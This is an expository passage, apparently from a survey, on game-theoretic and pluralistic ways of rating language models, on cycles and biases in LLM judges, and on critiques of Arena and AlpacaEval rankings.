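With 500 prompts and 17 models, Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria in which no player randomizes. These involve only five prompts. The king picks Gemini 1.5 Pro on two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two, and Gemini 1.5 Flash on one, and the rebel can pick any of the other 16 models. Such equilibria occur when one model beats all the others outright on some prompt, because the king and the prompt player then have the maximum payoff of 1 and the rebel loses a point whatever it does. A rating based on one of these equilibria would depend on a single prompt.

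Nash averaging selects the equilibrium with the highest entropy, but in general games this rule can break clone invariance. Liu and colleagues show this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, each gets −12. In one equilibrium each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and in two others one driver goes straight and the other swerves.

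Now give both drivers a second, identical way of going straight. A driver who goes straight can split the probability between the two copies, which raises the entropy. Adding up the two drivers' entropies gives:

| Equilibrium | Entropy in the original game | Highest entropy with the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Both usually swerve | 0.574 | 0.689 |
| One swerves, one goes straight | 0 | 0.693 |

The copies give neither driver a new option, but the rule now selects a different equilibrium. In the original equilibrium, swerving and going straight are each worth −1/12 to both drivers. In the new one, the driver who swerves gets −1 and would get −12 by going straight.

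### An entropy that recognizes copies

Liu and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with affinity entropy, which takes account of how similar the options are. In its simplest form, it is the chance that two independent draws from a mixture produce different options, if one counts exact copies as the same option. The general formula is:

H(x) = (1/p) × [1 − Σᵢ ((Ux)ᵢ)^(p+1)]

Here x lists the probabilities of the options, and p is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. K is a table of similarities between options, in which 1 means an exact copy and 0 means no similarity. Dividing each column of K by its (p+1)-norm gives U. When p is 1, as in the experiments, the norm of a column is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

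Suppose a player can choose A, B or a copy of B. Ordinary entropy is highest when each has a probability of 1/3, which gives B and its copy two thirds in total. With p = 1, affinity entropy becomes:

H = 1 − P(A)² − (P(B) + P(copy of B))²

This is highest when A has a probability of 1/2 and the two versions of B share the other 1/2. The maximum is 0.5, the same as without the copy.

Liu and colleagues measure how similar two options are by averaging the squared difference between their payoffs over everything the other players could do. Two prompts therefore count as copies if their payoffs match, regardless of how similar their wording is.

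The search for an equilibrium starts from the mixture with the highest affinity entropy. At first, each player receives a large penalty for moving away from this mixture. The computer solves this modified game, lowers the penalty a little, and solves again from the last solution, until almost no penalty remains. If the starting mixture maximized ordinary entropy instead, copies of a prompt would shift it and could lead to a different equilibrium.

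Liu and colleagues compared the equilibrium they reached with 127 others in which players randomize. All 128 produced different model ratings, so the ratings depend heavily on the rule for selecting an equilibrium. They argue that their choice was the least risky because it gave the best total payoff when the players might be following different equilibria from the list. However, they found the other 127 by searching for large differences in ratings, so the list is not a typical sample.

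### What developers would improve

Ratings also influence what developers work on. Liu and colleagues simulated this with models that have several independent skills, which each prompt weights differently. In every round, a developer adds a model that reaches first place under the chosen rating method. The prompt set either stays fixed or gains the best of 64 random prompts each round.

With Elo ratings, a developer gains most by improving the skill the prompts require most. If the average prompt is 50% coding, 30% mathematics and 20% writing, one extra point of coding skill raises a model's average margin by 0.5, and one extra point of writing skill raises it by 0.2. The next developer faces the same prompts and has the same reason to improve coding.

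Over 32 trials, the models' skills became steadily less balanced under Elo. Adding prompts worsened the imbalance, because the simulation chose the prompts that best separated the average pair of models. Once models differ mainly in coding, it chooses coding prompts, which increase the reward for coding still further. Liu and colleagues took this selection rule from Arena-Hard, a benchmark drawn from Arena prompts.

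Equilibrium ratings kept the skills more balanced. When the strongest models are all good at coding, coding prompts no longer separate them well, so the prompt player moves to another skill. The next developer then gains more by improving that skill.

The simulation measured balance by the entropy of the average skill profile, which doesn't measure how useful the models are. If half of users need help with code, they may prefer a model that specializes in it. Real skills also overlap, and developers care about more than a leaderboard. The simulation shows how maximizing an average rating can narrow development, but not how strongly Arena has affected real models.

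### Copying prompts to bring down one model

Liu and colleagues ran a test on real answers from 17 language models to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models eight times on each prompt, for a total of 544,000 judgments. Each model's answer came first in four of the eight, to limit the effect of any preference for the answer shown first.

Without added prompts, the equilibrium and Elo rankings were similar, with a few models moving one or two places. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first. It was also the judge, and language models may favour their own answers, so Liu and colleagues warn against treating the ranking as an objective assessment.

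They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini had done badly. They drew the copies at random, and each 0.1 drop in Gemini's average payoff on a prompt made that prompt about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. With 250 copies, Gemini had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500.

The method's design guarantees that exact copies don't matter, so the stable equilibrium ranking mainly confirms that the computation works. The rankings did change when Liu and colleagues used ordinary entropy to select the equilibrium, which is more informative because it shows that the problem with ordinary entropy affects real evaluation data as well as games like chicken.

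The judge's possible bias matters little for this comparison, because both methods used the same judgments. But equilibrium ratings can't correct such a bias. If a judge favours one model on every prompt, that model keeps its advantage even after duplicate prompts are removed.

Liu and colleagues also added up to 1,000 near-copies, changing their payoffs by random amounts of up to 0.01. The guarantee doesn't cover near-copies, but the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, while Elo again became increasingly skewed. Affinity entropy probably contributed little to this stability. With the published settings, the similarity between an original and a typical near-copy would be below 0.001, so the formula would treat them as almost unrelated.

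### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to choose an equilibrium. A coordinator draws a prompt and two models together, so the choice of model can depend on the prompt. If a player decides in advance to ignore the coordinator's plan and always pick the same option, the change in its expected payoff is called a deviation gain. The plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no deviation gain is above zero.

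The method finds the plan that minimizes the largest deviation gain. Some options have gains that cannot all go any lower, and these gains become their ratings. The method fixes these ratings and repeats the process for the remaining options until every option has a rating. Each round is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently, and there are at most as many rounds as options.

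Several plans may lead to the same deviation gains. Since the ratings are these gains, it doesn't matter which of these plans the computer finds. A copied option has the same deviation gain as the original, and Marris and colleagues prove that adding it doesn't change which combinations of gains are possible, so the ratings stay the same.

Suppose model A scores 1 on coding and 0 on writing, and model B scores 0 on coding and 1 on writing. Two players each pick a model, and each player's payoff is their model's score minus the other's. A coordinator can toss a coin to choose the task and give both players the model that is better at it. A player who always picks A instead ties on coding and loses by one point on writing, for an average loss of 0.5. Always picking B gives the same average loss. No plan can make both losses larger, so both models get a rating of −0.5. If someone adds a copy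 of the coding task, the coordinator can split coding's 50% between the two copies, and both ratings stay at −0.5.

Marris and colleagues used August 2024 data from LiveBench, a benchmark that scores language models on 18 tasks. They could not use Arena's votes because they needed results for every model on every prompt. Elo and the plain average gave almost identical ratings. Deviation ratings put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o in a four-way tie for first. Among these, Claude was especially good at generating code, Gemini at summarizing, and GPT-4o at Connections, a word-grouping puzzle.

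These models tie because different mixtures of tasks favour different models, and the method doesn't fix one mixture. The tie does not come from a cycle in the average margins. For any fixed mixture, the average margin between two models is the difference between their average scores, so the margins are additive and cannot cycle. A model that did at least as well as another on every task would never get a lower rating.

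The three-player game can also reduce the effect of an adversary who picks the hardest tasks. On a larger set of Atari results, Marris and colleagues ranked the human player 18th of 20 by plain average and seventh by deviation ratings in the three-player game, where three learning programs tied for first. The human had shared first place in the 2018 Nash averaging results.

Marris and colleagues also tested whether deviation ratings lead to better strategies over time. They started with eight random strategies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a simple form of poker, both plain averages and deviation ratings brought the strategies closer to an equilibrium of the full game. In Sheriff, a negotiation game, only deviation ratings did. But measuring closeness to equilibrium favours a rating based on equilibria, and average payoffs fell by similar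 amounts under both methods.

### Which prompts should count

Equilibrium ratings depend heavily on a small number of prompts, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Ignoring prompts that every strong model answers equally well seems reasonable, but an equilibrium could also give much of the weight to a single misjudged prompt, which would have little effect on a plain average over 500 prompts. Each pair of models had only eight judgments per prompt, so some differences will be large by luck, and the prompt player favors prompts with the largest differences.

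*Active Evaluation of General Agents*, which shares two authors with the three-player paper, gives some evidence for this concern. It compares how quickly different methods recover a known ranking as results come in. In one simulation with eight agents and 50 tasks, the average error in identifying and ordering the top three was 0.124 for two-player Nash averaging and 0.009 for Elo, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Atari data, using versions that update after every result, the error was 0.241 for Nash averaging and 0.037 for Elo. The paper attributes Nash averaging's poor results in the simulation to its adversarial choice of tasks, and suggests the same cause for Atari.

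These tests favour methods that follow the typical task, because they define the correct ranking as either the one the simulated tasks were varied from or the one that disagrees least with the Atari games. They also leave out the three-player game and deviation ratings, in which the prompt players have no reason to choose tasks that every agent fails. Even so, the tests suggest that Elo's theoretical problems don't necessarily make it worse in practice, at least when the aim is to find the ranking most tasks agree on.

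Repeated prompts may also reflect real demand. If thousands of people ask for help with spreadsheets, a model that does this well is more useful to them, and an average over their requests reflects that. A table of results looks the same whether one person submitted a prompt a thousand times or a thousand people submitted it once each, and the repetition doesn't affect a clone-invariant rating in either case. Marris and colleagues reply that people who submit prompts to Arena may not represent everyone who uses language models. That is a good reason to distrust Arena's mixture of prompts, but it doesn't make the equilibrium mixture any more representative. For someone choosing a model for everyday use, an average weighted by their own needs would be more useful than either.

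Someone trying to manipulate a ranking would probably reword a prompt rather than copy it exactly. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, note that most work on clone-invariant evaluation considers only exact copies. They propose a weighting for near-copies, mainly for social media posts. Their method links items within a certain distance of each other, and its simplest version treats items with exactly the same links as one group. Each group gets equal weight, divided among its members, and the final weights average the results over many distance cutoffs. They prove that the total weight of a campaign's near-copies has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how many there are. Someone still has to decide how to measure distance, and two prompts can be close in wording but test different skills.

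The three-player game is also hard to scale. Liu and colleagues can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but they acknowledge that scaling beyond that would be hard and that collecting the comparisons can be costly. Judging all 427 models on Arena's leaderboard as thoroughly as the 17 in their test would take about 364 million judgments, roughly 40 times the number of votes behind that leaderboard. Scoring each answer separately, as LiveBench does, requires far fewer judgments. But score differences on a single task are always additive, so this approach can't detect a judge whose preferences cycle on one prompt.

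Both methods still give each model one number, which, unlike an Elo rating, doesn't predict the chance of winning. The number also doesn't show which opponents a model beats, although splitting it into contributions from individual opponents recovers some of this information. Liu and colleagues did this for the three models that tied for first place in a version of their game based on coarse correlated equilibria. Comparisons with models from the same developer raised each model's rating most, while comparisons with the Mistral and Llama families lowered all three ratings.

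## Language-model judges whose preferences cycle

A language model made all the judgments in Liu and colleagues' test. Developers often use such LLM judges instead of people, who are slower and cost more. An LLM judge can also compare the same answers many times, so researchers can look for cycles on a single prompt, which Arena's votes rarely allow.

### Ranking against one baseline

AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, reduces the number of comparisons by testing every model against the same baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. It has 805 instructions, including coding problems and requests for information. For each instruction, a judge reads the model's answer and the baseline's answer and must pick the better one by replying with one of two labels. The probability it gives each label serves as the strength of its preference. A model's score is its average probability of beating the baseline.

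This works well if the judge's results are additive. A model's chance of beating any baseline then rises with its score, so every baseline gives the same order. But suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with a probability of 60%:

| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
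| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

Each model comes first under one baseline and last under another. The ranking can depend on the baseline even without a cycle. In the table that illustrated the Hodge decomposition, A beat both rivals, but it beat C only 73% of the time, while B beat C 88% of the time. B therefore comes first when C is the baseline.

### How often two judges were inconsistent

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model judges' preferences cycle, using answers from 20 models that appeared on both AlpacaEval and Arena. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four results.

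For each instruction and each set of three models, Xu and colleagues counted an average above 52.5% as a win, one below 47.5% as a loss, and anything between as a tie. A violation is any combination that no ranking could produce. Violations include cycles, but also cases where A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. Some of these cases with ties can fit additive scores. If A has a 52% chance against B, and B has a 52% chance against C, additive scores would give A a 54% chance against C, which this rule records as two ties and a win. Xu and colleagues also report rates without the tie category, where almost all violations are real cycles.

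| Models (AlpacaEval win rates) | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi-34B (30%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
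| Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%), GPT-4 (22%) | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, real cycles occurred on two of the 805 instructions for the most widely spaced models and on 23 for the most closely spaced. Both rates are far below the 25% that coin flips would produce.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, seems much less consistent only if ties count. It often chose answers by their position, so averaging the two orders left many results near 50%. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases decided the small differences that remained. A low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is good, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would never cycle.

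Their second measure uses the strength of each preference. For each pair in a set of three models, it predicts the result from the other two pairs, assuming that log-odds add, and then averages the distance between the predicted and actual probabilities. On this measure, GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency rose from 0.112 for the models furthest apart in quality to 0.143 for the closest, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's stayed near 0.26. Across all 1,140 sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the models were close in quality.

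### The order of the answers

For the three closest models, Xu and colleagues separated the instructions on which GPT-4-Turbo made the same three choices in both orders from those on which swapping the answers changed at least one choice:

| Effect of swapping the answers | Instructions | Violations, with ties | Violations, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice changed | 217 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one choice changed | 588 | 67 | 22 |

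So 67 of the 68 violations involved choices that depended on the order. The order may not have caused all 67, because when two answers are about equally good, a judge is more easily swayed by their order and also more likely to be inconsistent for other reasons. A better estimate of the order's effect comes from averaging both orders instead of picking one at random. This reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, and by the least for the three closest models.

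Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's own reasoning is a second cause. For these three models, the evidence for this is a single instruction. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing made it less sensitive to order, raising the number of unaffected instructions from 217 to 301. But violations rose from 68 to 153, and violations without ties rose from 23 to 47. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria for each instruction reduced violations only slightly, from 68 to 64.

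### Twenty baselines and twenty rankings

The 20 models formed no cycles when preferences were averaged over all instructions. But when Xu and colleagues used one judgment per pair in a random order, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Even without cycles, the ranking depended on which model was the baseline. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% against the other, so they tie if either is the baseline. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%, so GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher if Claude is the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% had the same rank in any two rankings.

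Some of these rank changes are probably due to chance. Four models had AlpacaEval win rates between 21.4% and 22.6%, and with 805 instructions the sampling error in each could be as large as 1.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues do not report how many rank changes were too large for sampling error to explain.

They attribute the model-level inconsistency to the judge's inconsistent choices on individual instructions, but a judge whose choices are transitive on every instruction could produce it too. If the judge ranks the models differently from one instruction to another, the average results can form a cycle, as with the three groups of users.

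### Comparing every model with every other

Xu and colleagues propose having the judge compare every pair of models on every instruction, in a round-robin tournament, and then fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results. This keeps one number per model but removes the fixed baseline.

They checked the resulting rankings against Arena's ranking of the same models in September 2024, in a version that Arena had corrected for the style of the answers. They also tried a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers. Spearman's correlation compares the models' rank positions. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it's easy to convert into a number of pairs:

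| Method | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs ordered differently from Arena, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| One baseline, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round-robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

With the length correction, switching from a single baseline to a round-robin put four more pairs of models in the right order. In two of those pairs, the single baseline had placed Qwen1.5-72B above GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The length correction fixed 17 or 18 pairs, so the judge's bias towards long answers caused many more ranking errors here than the choice of baseline.

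The Hodge decomposition explains why averaging over many opponents helps. A single baseline uses only one entry from each model's row of log-odds, and that entry includes a cyclic part. The cyclic parts in a row add up to zero, so the row's average contains none. In the table with log-odds of 2, 2 and 1, B ranked ahead of A when C was the baseline, but A ranks first by row average. A Bradley–Terry fit usually cancels the cyclic parts only approximately, although in this table the fitted scores equal the row averages.

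The inconsistency remains. The fitted scores give A a 73% chance of beating B and an 88% chance of beating C, when the true figures are the other way round. The scores also still depend on which models are included.

In a round-robin, the judge has to compare each new model with all the others. Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or Swim, reduces the number of opponents to about the base-2 logarithm of the number of models. The judge first compares the new model with a random opponent. The method then refits the scores and picks the opponent with the closest score, repeating until the model has had enough opponents. Adding a twentieth model takes five opponents instead of 19, and ranking all 20 from scratch takes 65 pairings instead of 190.

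In Xu and colleagues' tests without the length correction, Swim agreed with Arena almost as well as the full round-robin did. But Swim pairs models of similar strength, and the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was least consistent when comparing such models. When results aren't additive, the scores also depend on which models are paired, so Swim may bring back some of the dependence on opponents that the round-robin was meant to reduce.

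### Measurements from 2026

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three language-model judges on questions that need long, explanatory answers. GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of sets of three answers to the same question, Llama-4-Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-flash's in 15.3%. Jahan and colleagues call a set untestable if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third comparison then can't complete a cycle. If they left such sets out, a judge choosing at random would cycle in at least a third of the remaining sets, compared with a quarter of all sets.

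GPT-4o matched human choices in 69% of cases, and the other two judges did in 68%. Threefold differences in cycle rates therefore had little effect on how accurately the models judged individual pairs.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight systems' summaries of each of 30 articles, separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Depending on the judge and the quality, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples of summaries formed a cycle, but between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one. Most of this gap arises because eight summaries make 56 triples, so a 2% rate would produce about one cycle per article on average.

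The cycles were also unevenly spread across articles. Mistral-Small had the highest rate of cycles in coherence judgments, but half the articles had none. On one article, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles. Coin flips would average 14, and the maximum is 20. One odd judgment can create several cycles. If a judge is otherwise consistent but prefers the worst of the eight summaries to the best, that choice creates six cycles.

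Gupta and Kumar then ranked the systems by the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments, instead of by average win rate. For coherence, agreement with human rankings improved by one pair of systems for one judge, worsened by one pair for another, and stayed the same for the other two. This shows that the cycles had little effect on the overall ranking. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the cycles are sparse noise, but the result doesn't show what caused them.

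Cycles matter more directly when the judge ranks people. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had models decide which of two households should get homelessness services first, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should treat first. The researchers measured cycles with the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest possible number. For large groups, a cycle rate of 5% corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.8.

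Pokharel and colleagues also measured how much the final ranking changed when they repeated the procedure. Rankings can be unstable even when the preferences never cycle. For example, a program that shuffled the patients at random at the start of each run, then compared them according to that order, would never produce a cycle but would give a different ranking each time. In the study, Llama had the best coefficient of consistency, while Qwen gave the most stable rankings. They recommend checking both measures before using a model for such decisions.

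### Several orderings in one model

Cycles could also arise because a model switches between several consistent rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, each model repeatedly compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, showed each pair in both orders and gave the options random labels.

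Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one set of scores with random errors could explain the choices. Under such a model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. They measured how far the A-over-C rate fell short of this minimum on average, and compared the result with simulations from a single set of scores. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one, even when they kept the wording and order fixed. The typical excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas.

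This rules out a single set of scores with the same kind of error for every item, but not a single ranking. In the example where language model A is polarizing, B beat C 95% of the time and A beat C only 55% of the time, so A's shortfall is 40 points even though the results contain no cycle. Some choices did form cycles, however. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

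Their alternative is a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores:

P(A over B) = sum over orderings k of wₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × Pₖ(A over B)]

For each choice, the model draws ordering k with probability wₖ. It then decides by coin flip with probability αₖ, and otherwise uses that ordering's Bradley–Terry probability Pₖ. If the orderings are the three user groups' rankings, all equally likely, with scores far apart and no coin flips, the model reproduces the groups' two-to-one cycle.

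Chawla and colleagues also tested the mixture on comparisons left out of the fitting. They hid every comparison for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and repeated this until they had hidden each pair once. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden results at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas and small or absent for cities and jokes. Chawla and colleagues plot the gains but do not report their average size.

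On cities and jokes, the mixture still found several orderings for more than half of the models. The extra orderings barely improved the predictions, so finding several isn't enough to show that a model has them. The mixture also doesn't explain every inconsistency, since Gemma 3 12B failed the test for a single set of scores on all four tasks, but the mixture used only one ordering for it on three of them.

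Multiple orderings do not necessarily represent different values. One of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings put Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two others put it third. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, so all three are wrong. People's choices on moral dilemmas split in a way that is easier to interpret. One ordering, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favoured doctors and executives.

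Averaging repeated answers removes cycles that come from independent errors around one ranking, but if a model switches between orderings, more answers only give a more precise measurement of the cycle. When Xu and colleagues used four judgments per pair instead of one, the departure from additivity between whole models fell by about a quarter, which suggests that averaging can remove some of the errors made by judges of chatbot answers. The remaining departure could come from differences between instructions, from stable biases or from several orderings. Chawla and colleagues' finding shows that cycles need not be noise, but they did not study judges of chatbot answers, so it doesn't show how many of those judges' cycles come from switching between orderings.

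This uncertainty also affects proposals to discard inconsistent judgments. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) reword each prompt several ways, drop every rewording on which the judge's comparisons contain too many cycles, and fit the scores to the rest. This removes bad data if the cycles are errors. But if the judge cycles because the models are close or because it applies several reasonable standards, the filter removes the rewordings that a single ranking fits worst and makes the judge look more consistent than it is.

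## Arena's single ranking and users who disagree

On Arena, the judges are people, and a single ranking can fail many of them even when the votes contain no cycle. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, show this with two imaginary populations that rank six models:

| Population | Share of users | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 60% | ABCDEF |
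| | 40% | FEDCBA |
| Ten groups | 10% each | ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

For each of the 15 pairs of models, 60% of users in each population prefer the model that comes earlier in the alphabet. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore returns the same scores for both populations and ranks the models from A to F.

Suppose every user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the population with ten groups, everyone finds their favourite, because half the users rank A first, 30% B and 20% C. In the population with two camps, the larger camp finds its favourite, but the other 40% of users choose among the three models they like least. Replacing C with F would give the smaller camp its favourite, and the larger camp would still have A.

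The two populations produce identical tables of pairwise results, so more flexible methods that start from that table, such as multidimensional Elo, Nash averaging between models and maximal lotteries, cannot distinguish them. The populations differ only in which votes come from the same person. With two camps, everyone who prefers F to A also prefers F to B and C, whereas with ten groups nobody prefers F to all three. A site can detect this difference only by asking the same people about several pairs.

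### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues want a leaderboard to give a place near the top to any model that a large enough group prefers to everything above it. They use a condition from the theory of committee elections called local stability. The top k models are locally stable if, for every model X outside the top k:

share of users who prefer X to all of the top k ≤ 1/k

With two camps, 40% of users prefer F to all of A, B and C. This is above the 33% limit, so the top three fail. The top four and top five fail by more, because the limits fall to 25% and 20%. The order A, F, B, C, D, E passes at every length.

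For k = 1 the limit is 100%, so any model can come first. Local stability therefore helps people who will try several models, but not someone who wants to try only one. It also doesn't account for how much a user loses by not getting her favourite.

### Choosing models for the users left out

To choose k models, Haghtalab and colleagues adapt an existing committee algorithm that works in rounds. The first round fills about half of the places. The algorithm calculates a random mixture of committees of that size that is close to stable on average, then picks the committee in the mixture that leaves the fewest users dissatisfied. A user counts as satisfied if she likes her favourite model in the chosen committee at least as much as her favourite in about a quarter of committees drawn from the mixture. The algorithm then repeats the process for only the dissatisfied users, with half as many places.

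Haghtalab and colleagues turn committees into a ranking in two ways. The first method chooses committees of one, two, four, eight models and so on, then lists the members of each committee in turn, skipping models already listed. The order among the models each committee adds is arbitrary. The second method picks one model per round and ranks the models in the order it picked them.

They prove that at most about 16/k of users prefer any one outside model to the whole committee. For the ranking built from doubling committees, the limit rises to about 64/k. This limit is above 100% for a top ten, or even a top 60, so it guarantees nothing for lists that short. The second ranking method has no comparable guarantee. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether either method improves a leaderboard of realistic length.

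### Real categories, simulated users

For their main experiment, Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 top-rated models in a public set of Arena votes and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest categories of prompt. They then simulated a group of users for each category, with larger groups for categories that had more votes. Each user's ranking varies randomly around the category's ranking, and a parameter φ between 0 and 1 controls how much. Each additional pair of models that a ranking puts in the opposite order from the category's ranking multiplies its probability by φ, so users in a group largely agree when φ = 0.1 and hardly agree at all when φ = 0.9.

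| Variation within groups | Where the Bradley–Terry ranking fails local stability |
|---|---|
| φ = 0.1 | top four and top five |
| φ = 0.5 | top five |
| φ = 0.9 | nowhere |

Both new methods passed at every length and every level of variation. The second did slightly better, despite its weaker theory.

The failures of the Bradley–Terry ranking are much milder here than in the example with two camps. Two groups, which together contain 30% of the users, have an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro as their favourite, but the Bradley–Terry ranking puts it sixth. Most of these users, amounting to more than the limit of 25% of all users, prefer it to everything in the top four. But the second choices of the two groups are the later Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of ChatGPT-4o, which are first and second on the leaderboard. Local stability does not distinguish between a user who gets her second choice,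 perhaps a near-copy of her favourite, and one who gets her fourth.

The experiment also assumes that people who ask similar questions prefer similar models, which itself needs testing. That would take several votes from each person. In sample runs, the first ranking method used 24 comparisons from the median simulated user and the second used five, with each pair chosen based on earlier answers. Arena had fewer than three votes per user in early 2024, so neither method could have used those votes. Haghtalab and colleagues also assume that each user has one fixed ranking, but acknowledge that real preferences may change with the prompt.

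### Votes that cancel

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyse 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models, from conversations in 116 languages. They conclude that the single ranking hides groups with consistent but conflicting preferences.

Part of the paper's evidence is that many votes cancel out: a vote for A over B cancels with a vote for B over A. The abstract gives the share of cancelled votes as nearly two thirds, but the introduction gives it as 72.28%, a difference too large to be due to rounding.

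Neither figure is good evidence that users disagree. If A is rated 100 Elo points above B, a Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will win 64% of the votes and B 36%, so 72% of the votes cancel. If they are 20 points apart, 94% cancel. Votes between closely matched models cancel whether users have firm and opposite preferences or each user could easily have voted either way. Arena also used to favour pairs of similar strength, which makes more votes cancel. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge this effect of the pairing, but reply that it doesn't explain why rankings differ between languages.

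They also understate how often the higher-rated model should win. In May 2026, only 50 points separated first place from fiftieth on Arena, which they convert into a 53% chance that the top model wins. The correct figure on Arena's scale is 57%. Their conversion table uses powers of e where Elo uses powers of 10, so it also gives a model with a 400-point lead a 73% chance of winning instead of 91%. A 57% chance is still a small advantage, but it is more than twice as far from an even match as 53%.

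### Wider scores within languages

Moondra and colleagues next divided the votes by language, language family, task and combinations of these. They left out groups with fewer than 50 votes and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each of the other 388. Grok 4 was third in the global ranking but last of 52 in the ranking based on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was about a hundred times as wide within languages as in the global ranking. Moondra and colleagues interpret the wider gap as a sign that people who use the same language agree, since consistent votes push scores apart.

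Small samples also push scores apart. In a group with 50 votes, the average model appears fewer than two times. A model that wins all its votes has no finite best score, so the software stops at some large number. This probably explains a hundredfold increase in the spread of scores. Even if the global scores spanned only 100 points, a hundred times that would be 10,000 points, or odds of 10^25 to 1 on Arena's scale, which no realistic number of votes could establish.

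Some rankings are based on very little evidence, as one of the paper's own examples shows. In Italian creative writing, voters preferred a version of Llama 4 to GPT-4.1 mini and preferred o3 to an Amazon model, but no vote compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fit still ranked all four, with Llama first, o3 second, the Amazon model third and GPT-4.1 mini fourth.

Moondra and colleagues also test each group's ranking on the same votes they fitted it to, and on those votes it gives the winners much higher probabilities than the global ranking does. With 52 models, a ranking has 51 free score differences, so it can match nearly all of 50 votes even if the voters chose at random. A fairer test would fit each ranking to some of a language's votes and compare how well it and the global ranking predict the rest.

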